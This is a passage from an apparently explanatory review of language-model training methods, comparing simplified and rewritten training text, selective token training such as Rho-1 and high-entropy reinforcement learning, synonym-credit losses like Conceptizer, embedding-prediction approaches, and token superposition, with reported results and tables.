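On the science questions, the original text gave better results than the simplified text at five of the six model sizes, including the two smallest. This is evidence against the idea that complicated wording was crowding out facts, since simplifying it should then have helped the smallest models most. Simplified text did slightly better on one set of grammar questions at every size, by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

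The small models predicted simplified text better. As models shrank from 500 million to 28 million parameters, perplexity rose much less on simplified text than on the original. Part of that difference may come from measuring the rise in absolute terms, since a doubling from 5 to 10 is a smaller increase than a doubling from 10 to 20. But the easier predictions didn't clearly improve task performance.

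The test has two weaknesses. Simplifying the texts removes some content along with the style. One simplified text, for example, omits the writer's remark that she was sitting in her office. The models also trained on each text only once, which gave them few chances to memorise facts, so any capacity freed by simpler wording could have gone unused. A longer experiment that repeated the same facts might produce a different result.

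Saved capacity also makes it hard to explain how the gain from rewritten text varies with model size. Niklaus and colleagues repeated part of their work with student models from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters, and the gain stayed between 4.7 and 5.2 points. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rewritten text lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model more than that of a 300-million-parameter one. If the main benefit were freeing scarce capacity, the smaller models should have gained more.

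### The loss of variety

Rewritten text can improve the average score but weaken particular abilities. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages as tables, the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test, was 18.7 points higher than with original DCLM pages. But the score on HellaSwag, the test of plausible endings, fell from 9.3 to 7.7. The researchers caution that structured text may help partly because it resembles the tests.

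Too much consistency also seems to make the text less useful for training. Niklaus and colleagues used several small models to write maths problems from web pages. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, the Qwen 3 model began 7,619 with "Problem:", while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. Qwen had followed the instructions perfectly in an earlier sample, and SmolLM2 had often left out part of the solution. Yet across four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.6 points and those trained on Qwen's averaged 14.5. SmolLM2's post-training had also included rewriting, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

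A model trained only on clean, uniform text is less prepared for other kinds. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, training on rewritten pages without the originals made predictions much worse on several kinds of text, including books and Hacker News discussions. The rewritten pages contained few of the special characters and irregular layouts that appear in such text. Users' prompts also contain typing errors, fragments of code and requests for unusual formats.

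*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) trains a model on four formats instead of one. It presents the same questions as multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and open-ended, to test whether this makes the model's answers more consistent.

Mixing in original text limits the damage. When Niklaus and colleagues trained only on tutorials, the average score was 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half of the text was original. For maths problems, the difference was 0.1 points. In a separate test that varied the proportions, scores were highest when 60% to 80% of the text was rewritten and the rest was original web text.

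## Training on some tokens and not others

Instead of rewriting the training text, a developer can count the loss on only some of its tokens. The model still gets every token as input, but training ignores its predictions of the other tokens. This should help if learning to predict those tokens does harm, for instance by adding noise to the training signal.

### Noise from unpredictable tokens

Each training step compares the model's probabilities with the one token that appeared, so the gradient keeps fluctuating even when the predictions are perfect. If "flows" and "runs" are equally common and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, a training step on "flows" still raises the score of "flows" and lowers that of "runs", and a step on "runs" does the opposite.

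If p(w) is the true probability of the word w and the model's prediction is perfect, the average squared size of the gradient is

Σ p(w) (1 − p(w)) = 1 − Σ p(w)²

| What can come next | Average squared size of the gradient |
|---|---|
| One token | 0 |
| Two tokens, at 90% and 10% | 0.18 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 0.50 |
| Ten equally likely tokens | 0.90 |

More training doesn't reduce these values. A fact the model hasn't learned yet also produces large gradients, but they all push in the same direction. If the pushes stayed the same size, 100 in the same direction would have 100 times the effect of one, while 100 in random directions would typically have about ten times the effect.

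Developers limit the noise by using more text for each update and taking smaller steps late in training. Soft targets, which assign probability to several synonyms, would reduce noise in the training signal itself.

### An experiment on combining facts

For their experiment on combining facts, Zhang and Chen invented 1,000 entities, split them into two groups, and gave each entity ten facts. Some training sentences stated one fact, such as "Anna's mother is Beth". Others combined two, such as "Anna's mother's birthplace is Leeds", without naming Beth. The training data stated every fact about both groups individually, but the combined sentences were all about the first group. The test asked questions about the second group that required combining two facts.

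A standard eight-layer transformer never got more than 1.2% of these questions right, whether it was trained on every token or only on the answers. Neither did a model that passed each sentence through the same four layers twice. Zhang and Chen therefore built a version that feeds its prediction of the intermediate entity (Beth) into the second pass as if it were a word in the text. This version could learn the task.

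Three kinds of token in the sentences were unpredictable: which relation followed "Anna's", whether the sentence then stopped at one relation or added another, and which relation came second. To separate their effects, Zhang and Chen compared the model's probabilities q with two other sets. The training frequencies, p_train, are how often each token followed a given context in the training text. The general frequencies, p_ref, are the best predictions from the relevant facts alone, treating all entities alike. The loss then splits into three parts:

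loss = entropy of p_train + KL divergence of p_ref from p_train + average of log(p_ref / q)

The entropy came to 0.52 nats per predicted token and the KL divergence to 0.17. The model can't change either, but it can push the last part below zero by memorising chance patterns in the training text. After "Anna's mother's", for example, only about two of Beth's ten relations appeared. The general frequencies give each of the ten a probability of 1/10. If two appeared once each, a model that has memorised them can give each a probability of 1/2, which reduces the loss by ln 5, or 1.61 nats, each time but doesn't help with new questions.

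If e is the list with a one at the token that appeared and zeros elsewhere, the gradient q − e splits in a similar way:

q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

| Part of the gradient | Effect |
|---|---|
| q − p_ref | moves the model towards the general frequencies |
| p_ref − p_train | moves it towards memorising the training frequencies |
| p_train − e | adds noise that averages to zero |

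Zhang and Chen removed these parts one at a time by changing what the model had to predict at the unpredictable tokens. They left the other tokens unchanged, except in the answers-only condition, where the model had to predict only the answer. The accuracies are averages over six runs.

| Target at the unpredictable tokens | Parts of the gradient left | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
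| The token that appeared | all three | 78% | 49% |
| Training frequencies | general frequencies and memorisation | 93% | 73% |
| General frequencies | general frequencies only | 93% | 58% |
| None (answers only) | none | 99% | 99% |

In all six runs, training on every token led to lower final accuracy than training on answers alone. Removing the noise recovered about half of the difference. Also removing the pressure to memorise brought no further gain, so neither explains the whole decline. A model trained on noiseless, correct targets still got worse at combining facts.

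Most of that remaining damage came from one token, the second relation. With general frequencies as targets, leaving this token out of the loss restored the final accuracy to 99%. Adding it to answers-only training lowered the final accuracy to 37%. With ordinary targets, leaving it out raised the final accuracy only from 49% to 61%, so the other unpredictable tokens also did some harm. But the non-answer tokens of the single-fact sentences helped, since dropping them lowered accuracy from 58% to 41%.

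A related design suggests one way that a target can do harm without being noisy. In that design, the model had to identify "Beth" at the same position where it had to predict the second relation. It never learned to answer the test questions until Zhang and Chen removed that prediction from the loss, so that the model could use the position to identify the mother instead of predicting what the sentence would mention next. Accuracy then peaked at 93% but later fell to 6%, so removing the conflict did not prevent the decline.

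Zhang and Chen found that the decline occurred mainly in the second step, from Beth to her birthplace. The models still identified Beth in most cases and answered all the single-fact questions about the second group. Changing the optimizer's settings did not reliably prevent the decline, and its mechanism remains unknown. The comparison was also less clear with another common way of encoding word order, where the answers-only model itself ended at 82%.

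The experiment supports the claim that predicting every token can interfere with reasoning, although the troublesome token was a matter of content, not wording.

### Choosing tokens by position

Zhang and Chen knew which tokens were answers. Ordinary text has no such markings, so a developer needs a rule for choosing tokens. Position is one of the simplest. Tokens near the start of a training sequence are harder to predict because the model has less context for them. In Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, the average loss at position i closely follows

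L = a₀ / (1 + a₁(i − 1)) + a₂

For a model with 468 million parameters, the fitted constants give a loss of 5.12 nats at the first position, 2.88 at the 11th, 2.01 at the 101st and 1.88 at the 1,001st. Training might work better with less weight on the early tokens, where much of the loss comes from missing context, or on the late ones, which are already easier to predict.

Xiong and colleagues tested both ideas. They trained two models normally on 100 billion tokens, then halved the weight of some positions for the remaining 300 billion. The scores are average accuracies on eight common-sense tests.

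| Positions with half weight | 468 million parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 56.0% |
| First 10% | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| Middle 80% | 50.4% | 55.5% |
| Last 10% | 50.8% | 55.9% |

No scheme beat equal weights on both models, and the differences are small. Xiong and colleagues had also found that after the early part of training, the loss fell at the same rate at every position, so no position was falling behind. But a token's position is a poor guide to whether it carries content or wording, and this result doesn't rule out a better weighting scheme.

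### Choosing tokens by excess loss

A rule based on loss alone would favour random tokens, because they have a high loss however long the model trains. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, instead estimate how much of each token's loss the model could remove. They first train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen collection of text. If q is the probability that the model in training gives to a token and r is the probability from the reference model, then

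excess loss = log₂ 1/q − log₂ 1/r = log₂ r/q

The training loss includes only the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch. In this invented example, the model has learned that rivers flow into seas, but not which sea the Danube flows into.

| Token | Model's probability | Reference model's probability | Model's loss (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flows", where "runs" is as likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
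| "Black" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.32 | 3.17 |
| "Sea" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Part of a random serial number | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.00 |

The serial number has the highest loss, but neither model can predict it, so its excess loss is zero. The synonym's excess loss is also zero. Only "Black" has a high excess loss, because the reference model shows that it can be learned.

Training may still include a token that scores zero. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for their smaller model and 70% for their larger one, so if few tokens score above zero, many synonyms will remain in training. The score can also favour the reference model's style. If the reference model gave "flows" a probability of 0.8 and "runs" 0.2, while the model in training gave each 0.5, "flows" would score 0.68 bits and "runs" −1.32. Training would then tend to keep "flows" and skip "runs", even if writers used them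 equally often.

Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on held-out text to see how many tokens it was still learning. Loss stayed low on about 51% of tokens, fell clearly on only 26%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%. The tokens whose loss stayed high were probably inherently hard to predict.

They then compared ordinary and selective training on the same 15 billion tokens. The scores are average accuracies on nine maths tests, and on seven tests after both models had trained further on worked solutions.

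| Model | Stage | Ordinary training | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Before further training | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Before further training | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | After further training | 50.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | After further training | 72.6% | 75.3% |

These gains are large, but the selective model benefited, through the scores, from text that played no part in the ordinary model's training. The reference model had been trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality maths, some of it written by GPT models. The gains may have been smaller after further training because worked solutions supplied some of what the selection had provided.

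Lin and colleagues also ran a version without the curated text, which is a better test of whether skipping noisy tokens helps. They trained the reference model on the same web pages and used its loss and entropy to filter out noise. Average accuracy on six of the maths tests rose by 3.3 points, from 21.5% to 24.8%, much less than the 22.6-point gain on the same tests in the main experiment. The scoring rule also changed, so the curated text may not account for the whole difference.

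Token counts also overstate the savings in computation. Lin and colleagues count only the selected tokens as training tokens, which reduces TinyLlama's total from 15 billion to 9 billion. But the model still has to process the skipped tokens, since they are context for the others. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that selection saves work only in the model's final layer, a negligible amount for very large models. Training the reference model and scoring the text require additional computation.

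### Later tests of selective training

An independent test found no benefit from Rho-1 when training started from scratch. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) trained models with 124 million parameters on general text, using about the same amount of computation for each method. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 38.53% with Rho-1 and 38.52% with ordinary training.

This doesn't directly contradict Lin and colleagues' results. They started from models already trained on English and specialised them in mathematics, using a reference model trained on text suited to the tests. A new model trained on general text has more to learn from almost every token and has no single subject to specialise in.

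Bal and colleagues propose nearly the opposite rule. Their method, ESLM, needs no reference model. It keeps the sequences and tokens with high loss or high entropy, including any random synonyms and serial numbers, and drops the rest. Its average accuracy across tasks was 39.4% when selecting by loss and 39.0% when selecting by entropy. The standard errors reported for the individual tasks imply an error of about 0.6 points on each average, so the advantage over ordinary training could be due to chance. Bal and colleagues also reported each model's best accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy.

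ESLM reached a given loss with less computation, up to 22.5% less for a model with 350 million parameters. It typically dropped only the easiest 5% to 20% of tokens at each stage, so this suggests that training can skip some predictable material without losing much, but it is almost no evidence on whether unpredictable wording does harm. Training also took longer, because current hardware handles irregular selections poorly. At 124 million parameters, ESLM took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach the target loss, compared with 5.3 hours for ordinary training. Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as ESLM.

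Researchers have since applied token selection to post-training. *ssToken* (2025) says that reference models brought substantial gains in earlier work on selection, but calls for more practical methods. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) scores tokens in a similar way when training a model on people's preferences, and finds that stronger reference models give better scores. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares Rho-1 with other methods for training on instructions, keeping the number of selected tokens as equal as possible. The comparison includes randomly selected tokens, which helps separate the effect of choosing good tokens from the effect of training on fewer.

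### Reinforcement learning on high-entropy tokens

Training on only the most uncertain tokens has produced much larger gains in reinforcement learning. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model wrote in answer to competition maths problems. At about half of the tokens, the model's entropy was below 0.01 nats, which means that one token had nearly all the probability. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

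The tokens with the highest average entropy were often words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "however", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks", because the choice of token there can send the reasoning in different directions.

They checked this by changing how randomly the model chose its tokens. Reducing randomness at the forks lowered its scores much more than reducing it at other tokens. Increasing randomness at the forks gave much better results than increasing it at other tokens, where it could make the model write nonsense.

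Wang and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers but updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table shows how scores changed compared with using every token.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +5.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |

Qwen3-8B did about as well with either method. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forks let a model explore different approaches, and that smaller models may lack the capacity to benefit from more exploration. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so 11 points is about three questions. All the results come from one family of models.

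After reinforcement learning, about 87% of the 14-billion-parameter model's highest-entropy positions were the same as the base model's. Pretraining had therefore already established where the model would be uncertain, and reinforcement learning mainly changed which tokens it chose there.

### Decisions and choices of words

These methods seem to conflict in how they treat uncertain tokens. Lin and colleagues used entropy to filter out noise, while Wang and colleagues used it to find the tokens worth training on. High entropy can mean either that the reasoning could still go in different directions or that several words would do equally well.

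The reward makes it possible to distinguish these cases. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets eight right. In each attempt, it makes two choices, both with a probability of 0.5. In the type of reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues used, each token in a correct attempt gets a weight of +1 and each token in a wrong one gets −1. To update the scores, count the chosen token as 1 and every other possible token as 0, subtract the model's probability for each, and multiply by the weight.

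| Choice | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Total push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "so" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Write "thus" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Rewrite the formula first | 7 | 1 | +6 |
| Calculate directly | 1 | 7 | −6 |

Both choices have the same entropy, but only the one that affects the answer gets a consistent push. The pushes on "so" and "thus" cancel out on average, though in any one batch one of them may get a larger push by chance. A token that the model is almost certain to write gets almost no push whatever the reward, because the prediction already nearly matches the choice.

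Pretraining has no such reward. If half of the training texts rewrite the formula and half calculate directly, the model learns to do each half the time, just as it does with "so" and "thus". A reference model partly makes up for this by showing whether a better model could have predicted what came next, but it can't show whether the choice mattered. If a good mathematician might reasonably take either approach, both models will be uncertain, and a decisive step will score as low as a choice between synonyms.

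Even when training uses a reward, entropy is only a rough guide to which tokens matter. Fu and colleagues classified only 4.9% of tokens as places where two models' choices led to different reasoning, so many of the 20% that Wang and colleagues kept may be choices of wording that don't affect the reasoning. But keeping only the 10% with the highest entropy gave worse results, which suggests that some important decisions have lower entropy than many choices between synonyms.

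## Training models to predict meaning instead of exact words

A model trained only on selected tokens must still predict each of those tokens exactly. Some researchers instead give the model credit for any wording with the right meaning, or train it to predict a representation of the meaning and leave the wording to a later step.

These methods test the complaint about wasted capacity more directly than the other remedies do. If exact wording takes up much of a model's capacity, a model trained to predict meaning should do clearly better on tasks than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, training text and training compute.

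### Credit for synonyms

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, averaged the log loss over a set of acceptable words. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, added up the words' probabilities and took the logarithm of the total. For n acceptable words w, the two losses are

averaged loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(w)

pooled loss = −log Σ p(w)

In the sun-safety passage, a model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. Ordinary training pushes the score of "protection" down by 0.32. If the acceptable set contains these two words, each of the two new losses pushes both scores up by 0.18.

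The losses behave differently when one synonym is much rarer. Suppose a model gives "safety" a probability of 50% and "care" 1%, both words count as acceptable, and the actual word in the text is "safety".

| Loss | Push on "safety" | Push on "care" | Probabilities that give the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.50 | −0.01 | the frequencies with which writers use each word |
| Averaged | 0.00 | +0.49 | 50% each |
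| Pooled | +0.48 | +0.01 | any split that adds up to 100% |

The averaged loss trains the model to treat "care" and "safety" as equally likely, which they aren't. The pooled loss doesn't teach the model anything false, but it also doesn't train it to predict which word people prefer.

Iyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B further on about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and newspaper abstracts, changing only the nouns. They list "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms for "cake", so a model could lose facts as well as wording. They then tuned each model on seven classification tasks and concluded that the new objectives consistently beat ordinary training.

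Their scores don't support such a clear conclusion. A model trained in the ordinary way had the highest score on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On the language tests in GLUE, one version of the averaged loss scored 84% after training on YouTube comments and 34% after training on all three sources. The choice of text therefore mattered more than most of the differences between objectives. In an earlier draft of *Beyond Tokens*, all the tuned models performed about equally well. The original Llama model, tuned on GLUE without the extra training, scored 87% in that draft and 34% in the later version, so the later comparison may have had a weak baseline.

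Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test on nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model proposed synonyms from its own 100 most likely next tokens, and a filter removed those that did not fit the sentence. After training on about 2 million tokens, the models' judgements of sentence similarity agreed better with people's. The models also scored higher on science questions, but not on commonsense questions.

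Compared with ordinary training on the same text, the new loss lowered perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives but raised overall perplexity by one to two points. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as capacity shifting towards words that carry more meaning, although they measured prediction errors rather than capacity. Giving nouns, verbs and adjectives five times the usual weight in ordinary training lowered their perplexity even further but improved the similarity judgements less.

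Applying the pooled loss to one word per passage improved the similarity judgements about as much as applying it to every suitable word. Training on so few words is unlikely to have removed much of the models' information about wording. It more likely changed how they represented words they had already learned.

### How Conceptizer works

*Conceptizer*, from October 2026, replaces separate synonym lists with a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts, each a list of words that can stand in for one another. To build it, Zheng and Shani collected up to 25 uses of each noun, verb and adjective from educational web pages. They gathered candidate synonyms from two language models and WordNet, a database of word meanings, then used a third model, gpt-oss-120B, to select the ones that fitted each sentence. For "safety" in the sun-safety passage, this left "protection", "prevention" and "care" out of 43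 candidates.

A program then grouped the synonyms of each word into senses and merged similar senses of different words into concepts. Concept 1450, for example, contains "safety", "protection", "security" and other words for defence. The same vocabulary works for every model, because each model's tokens are matched to the words in the lists.

The next step turns the model's token probabilities into concept probabilities. A token that belongs to several concepts divides its probability equally among them:

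P(c) = Σ p(v) / k(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, k(v) is the number of concepts it belongs to, and the sum runs over the tokens in concept c. "Safety" belongs to nine concepts and "protection" to 22. Each has a probability of 32%, so they add 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively, to concept 1450, which has 5.2% in total.

The training target is also a set of concept probabilities. The observed word gets a weight of 1, and each synonym gets a weight based on how often the judge accepted it across the collected sentences. "Protection" gets 0.96, "prevention" 0.63 and "care" 0.11. Zheng and Shani scale these weights to add up to 100%, then assign all of the share for "safety" and just over half of the shares for "protection" and "prevention" to concept 1450. That concept therefore has a target of 68.7%, and the other 31.3% is split among 68 related concepts.

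Training combines three losses:

total loss = next-token loss + 0.6 × concept loss + 0.5 × retention loss

- The next-token loss is ordinary log loss on every token.
- The concept loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's concept probabilities. It applies to only 0.15% to 0.24% of tokens, those with a suitable concept and synonyms.
- The retention loss applies to all the other tokens and keeps the model's predictions close to those it made before this training.

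At the first step, the concept loss pushes "safety" up by 0.19 and "protection" up by 0.02, while the next-token loss still pushes "protection" down by 0.32. The net push on "protection" is upward because each loss is an average over its own tokens, and so few tokens have a concept target that each one counts about 400 times as much in the concept loss as in the next-token loss.

After training with Conceptizer, the smallest Llama model gave "protection" a probability of 42% in this passage and "safety" 26%, compared with 39% and 34% after ordinary training on the same text. The total for "safety" and its three accepted synonyms was lower with Conceptizer, at 71% against 76%. It was also lower in the smallest Falcon3 model but higher in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. This is one passage from the training text, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of its overall effect.

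### Where Conceptizer's gains come from

Zheng and Shani trained nine models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and compared each with three others. The first was the original model. The second had ordinary further training on the same text, including the retention loss. The third was trained with the concept loss, but with randomized synonyms taken from a different word's target, to test whether the synonyms had to be correct.

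Conceptizer did better in 26 of the 27 comparisons on four sets of science questions, and in 26 of 27 on nine tasks that involved recognising sentiment, emotion or toxic language. The table gives averages over the nine models, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Science questions | Sentiment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 56.8% |
| Ordinary further training | 65.2% | 56.4% |
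| Randomized synonyms | 65.5% | 55.9% |
| Conceptizer | 66.4% | 57.2% |

Conceptizer's gains over ordinary further training were consistent but small, ranging from 0.54 to 1.90 percentage points on science questions and from 0.46 to 1.01 on sentiment. On commonsense questions, Conceptizer, ordinary further training and no further training each gave the best result for three of the nine models. On a wider set of 40 tasks that use a model's internal representations of text, ordinary training had the best average for five models and Conceptizer for three.

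The randomized synonyms show that spreading credit over arbitrary words doesn't explain the gains. They don't rule out that the model benefits from the extra weight on the observed word, since a random target no longer points to that word's meaning. To test this, Zheng and Shani dropped the concepts and put the same extra weight on the observed word alone, using the smallest model in each family.

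| Training | Science questions, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.4% |
| Extra weight on the observed word | 62.9% |
| Conceptizer | 62.8% |

Rewarding the exact word more strongly therefore helped as much as sharing the reward with its synonyms. Scores on the sentiment tasks were also about the same. Each figure comes from one training run per model, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But the result suggests that the gains on tasks come mostly from concentrating on certain content words, as selective training does, and not from giving credit for synonyms. Conceptizer did give the synonyms more probability, and its overall perplexity was lower than that of the model trained with the extra weight alone.

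Compared with ordinary training, the method raised scores on science questions by an average of 1.4 points for the smallest model in each family, 1.3 for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest. We would expect this pattern if the method relieved a shortage of capacity, but also if the larger models had less to learn from this text.

Conceptizer can't show how much capacity pretraining wastes. All nine models had already learned to predict exact words in pretraining, and Zheng and Shani trained only a small set of added parameters. A fair test would train two models from the start, one with the concept loss and one without. It would also need to count the computation used to propose and judge synonyms, which Zheng and Shani did with language models of 70 to 120 billion parameters.

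### Predicting a representation

Another group of methods predicts an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, an image or a video. LeCun argues for this approach with the example of a video camera moving past a tree. Nobody can predict how every leaf will look in the next frame. A model that predicts pixels still has to predict the leaves, but one that predicts an embedding can ignore them if the embedding omits them. He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. VL-JEPA applies the same reasoning to text, where different descriptions of a dark room can have similar embeddings.

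If the model can change the embeddings as well as the predictions, it can give every text the same embedding and predict it perfectly. Researchers call this problem collapse. It cannot happen with ordinary token prediction, because the text fixes the targets.

| Method | What the model predicts | What prevents a trivial solution | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Models | the embedding of the next sentence | a fixed sentence encoder | a separate decoder |
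| CoCoMix | features that another language model uses | fixed features, plus token prediction | ordinary token prediction |
| ConceptLM | a learned code for the next few tokens | token prediction | ordinary token prediction |
| LLM-JEPA | the embedding of the same content in another form | token prediction | ordinary token prediction |
| VL-JEPA | the embedding of a text about an image or video | a loss that separates different answers | a small decoder, when needed |

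Large Concept Models, which Meta introduced in 2024, come closest to removing word choice from the main model. An encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, the main model predicts the next embedding, and a decoder turns that embedding into a sentence. In Meta's tests on 1.6-billion-parameter models tuned to write stories, a token-based model of about the same size scored slightly higher on overlap with the reference text. That measure favours exact wording, which puts a model designed to ignore wording at a disadvantage, but the comparison also gives no evidence that removing word choice frees much of the model's capacity.

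CoCoMix keeps token prediction and adds a second task, in which the model predicts features found inside an already trained language model and mixes those predictions into its own computation. In its developers' largest comparison, a 1.4-billion-parameter model matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. This is a gain in pretraining itself, but the features bring in outside knowledge because they come from another model, which learned them by predicting exact tokens.

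ConceptLM gives each group of four tokens a code from a learned vocabulary. The model predicts the code and uses it to help predict the tokens. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) reports average gains on nine tasks of 0.2 percentage points with two added concept layers, 0.8 with six and 0.2 with ten. The improvement in log loss was larger when the training sequences were longer. Since the concept layers process one position for several tokens, they can use more of their computation to connect distant parts of the text. This benefit comes from having fewer positions to process, and a model could get it without ignoring any wording.

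LLM-JEPA needs two versions of the same content, such as a description of a program and its code. It trains the model to predict the embedding of one from the embedding of the other. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-JEPA clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning for tasks such as writing database queries and solving school maths problems, with both Llama and Gemma models. But most text has no second version, which limits the method's use in pretraining. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) also argue that close agreement between embeddings doesn't guarantee accurate or stable predictions. They store earlier training pairs and show them to the model again, and report better results than LLM-JEPA on four collections of tasks.

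VL-JEPA has the strongest result from a matched comparison. With half as many trainable parameters, it outperformed a token-predicting model that used the same image encoder and training data. Many of its tasks require only choosing a label or finding a matching video, so the model can compare embeddings without writing anything. A chatbot or a coding assistant has to write, so some part of the system must learn wording. VL-JEPA also starts from components built from ordinary language models, so it does not show that a system could learn language this way from the beginning.

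### Why one embedding suits text badly

In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) argue that predicting a single embedding works for images because the surrounding image usually determines a missing part, apart from small differences. A missing piece of text, however, can have several quite different meanings.

Take the sentence "Overnight, the patient's condition ...", and suppose that "improved" and "worsened" are equally likely. Let their embeddings be the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, (0, 0), which may represent neither outcome. In general,

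expected squared error = squared distance from the average + variance of the possible targets

Better prediction reduces only the first term, which is already zero in this example. The variance is 1, and the encoder can remove it by moving both words to the same point, but then the embedding no longer shows whether the patient recovered. A token-predicting model avoids this problem because it can give each word a probability of 50%.

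Merging the two points would be right for synonyms, but the squared error treats uncertainty about content the same way as uncertainty about wording. The loss doesn't train the encoder to merge "safety" with "protection" while keeping "improved" apart from "worsened".

Dinh and Vo tested the argument by training an image model on 100,000 photographs and a text model on 100,000 sentences, using the same kind of loss for both. The text model had to predict the embeddings of hidden stretches of one to five tokens. Its embeddings became more and more alike and transferred poorly to other tasks, while the image model stayed stable. Five runs on different samples of sentences showed the same pattern.

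The test was small, and Dinh and Vo chose a training schedule that slowed the collapse enough to observe it instead of looking for one that avoided it. Their result applies to predicting one point with squared error, not to every method that predicts embeddings. Meta's team found a similar limit with Large Concept Models, where predicting one average embedding worked much worse than generating one of several possible embeddings with diffusion. Dinh and Vo note that LLM-JEPA avoids relying on a single point by keeping token prediction.

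### Training on bags of tokens

Token superposition replaces next-token prediction for only part of pretraining. In Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026), a model spends the first 20% to 40% of its training steps on "bags" of consecutive tokens. It reads the average of the embeddings in each bag and predicts which tokens the next bag contains, but not their order. For the remaining steps, it trains on ordinary next-token prediction.

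In the Danube sentence, one bag might contain "flows", "into", "the" and "Black". The best possible prediction gives each token a probability of 25%, so the loss cannot fall below 2 bits per token even if the model identifies all four tokens correctly. But the model processes four tokens with about as much compute as one. A model trained only this way would write nonsense because it would never learn to put words in order.

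The table compares runs of a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Tokens read | GPU-hours | Final loss (nats) | HellaSwag | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| Superposition, then ordinary | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 | 62.4% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 | 63.9% | 67.3% |

Superposition did much better with equal computation but slightly worse with equal text, although in the latter case it took only 40% as long. The gain therefore depends on having extra text to train on, and a developer with plenty of computation but little text would get worse results by using it.

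Nous Research also trained a model with 10 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Superposition reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary training with 39% as many GPU-hours, while training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 1.05 trillion. Scores on four tests were 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

These results are good evidence that a model does not need exact next-token targets throughout pretraining. More direct evidence comes from a further experiment, in which a smaller model read single tokens as usual but predicted bags for half of its training. It still ended up better than with ordinary training, without using extra text.

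A bag contains the same tokens as the original text, so if the writer chose "safety", the model gets no credit for predicting "protection". Superposition relaxes only the requirement to predict order, so we can't use it to measure how much capacity goes to choosing between synonyms. The final model also still has to learn exact wording, and Nous Research found that training on bags for half of the steps or more left too little time to recover.

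### The case for exact tokens

One reason to predict exact words is that wording carries evidence about meaning. A journalist who writes that a company "claimed" a result expresses more doubt than one who writes that it "showed" a result. Dialect and spelling can reveal where someone comes from. Some phrases are also names, so a synonym for "Hierarchy of needs" would not identify Maslow's theory. A model that learned to treat such wordings as equivalent would lose information a user might need.

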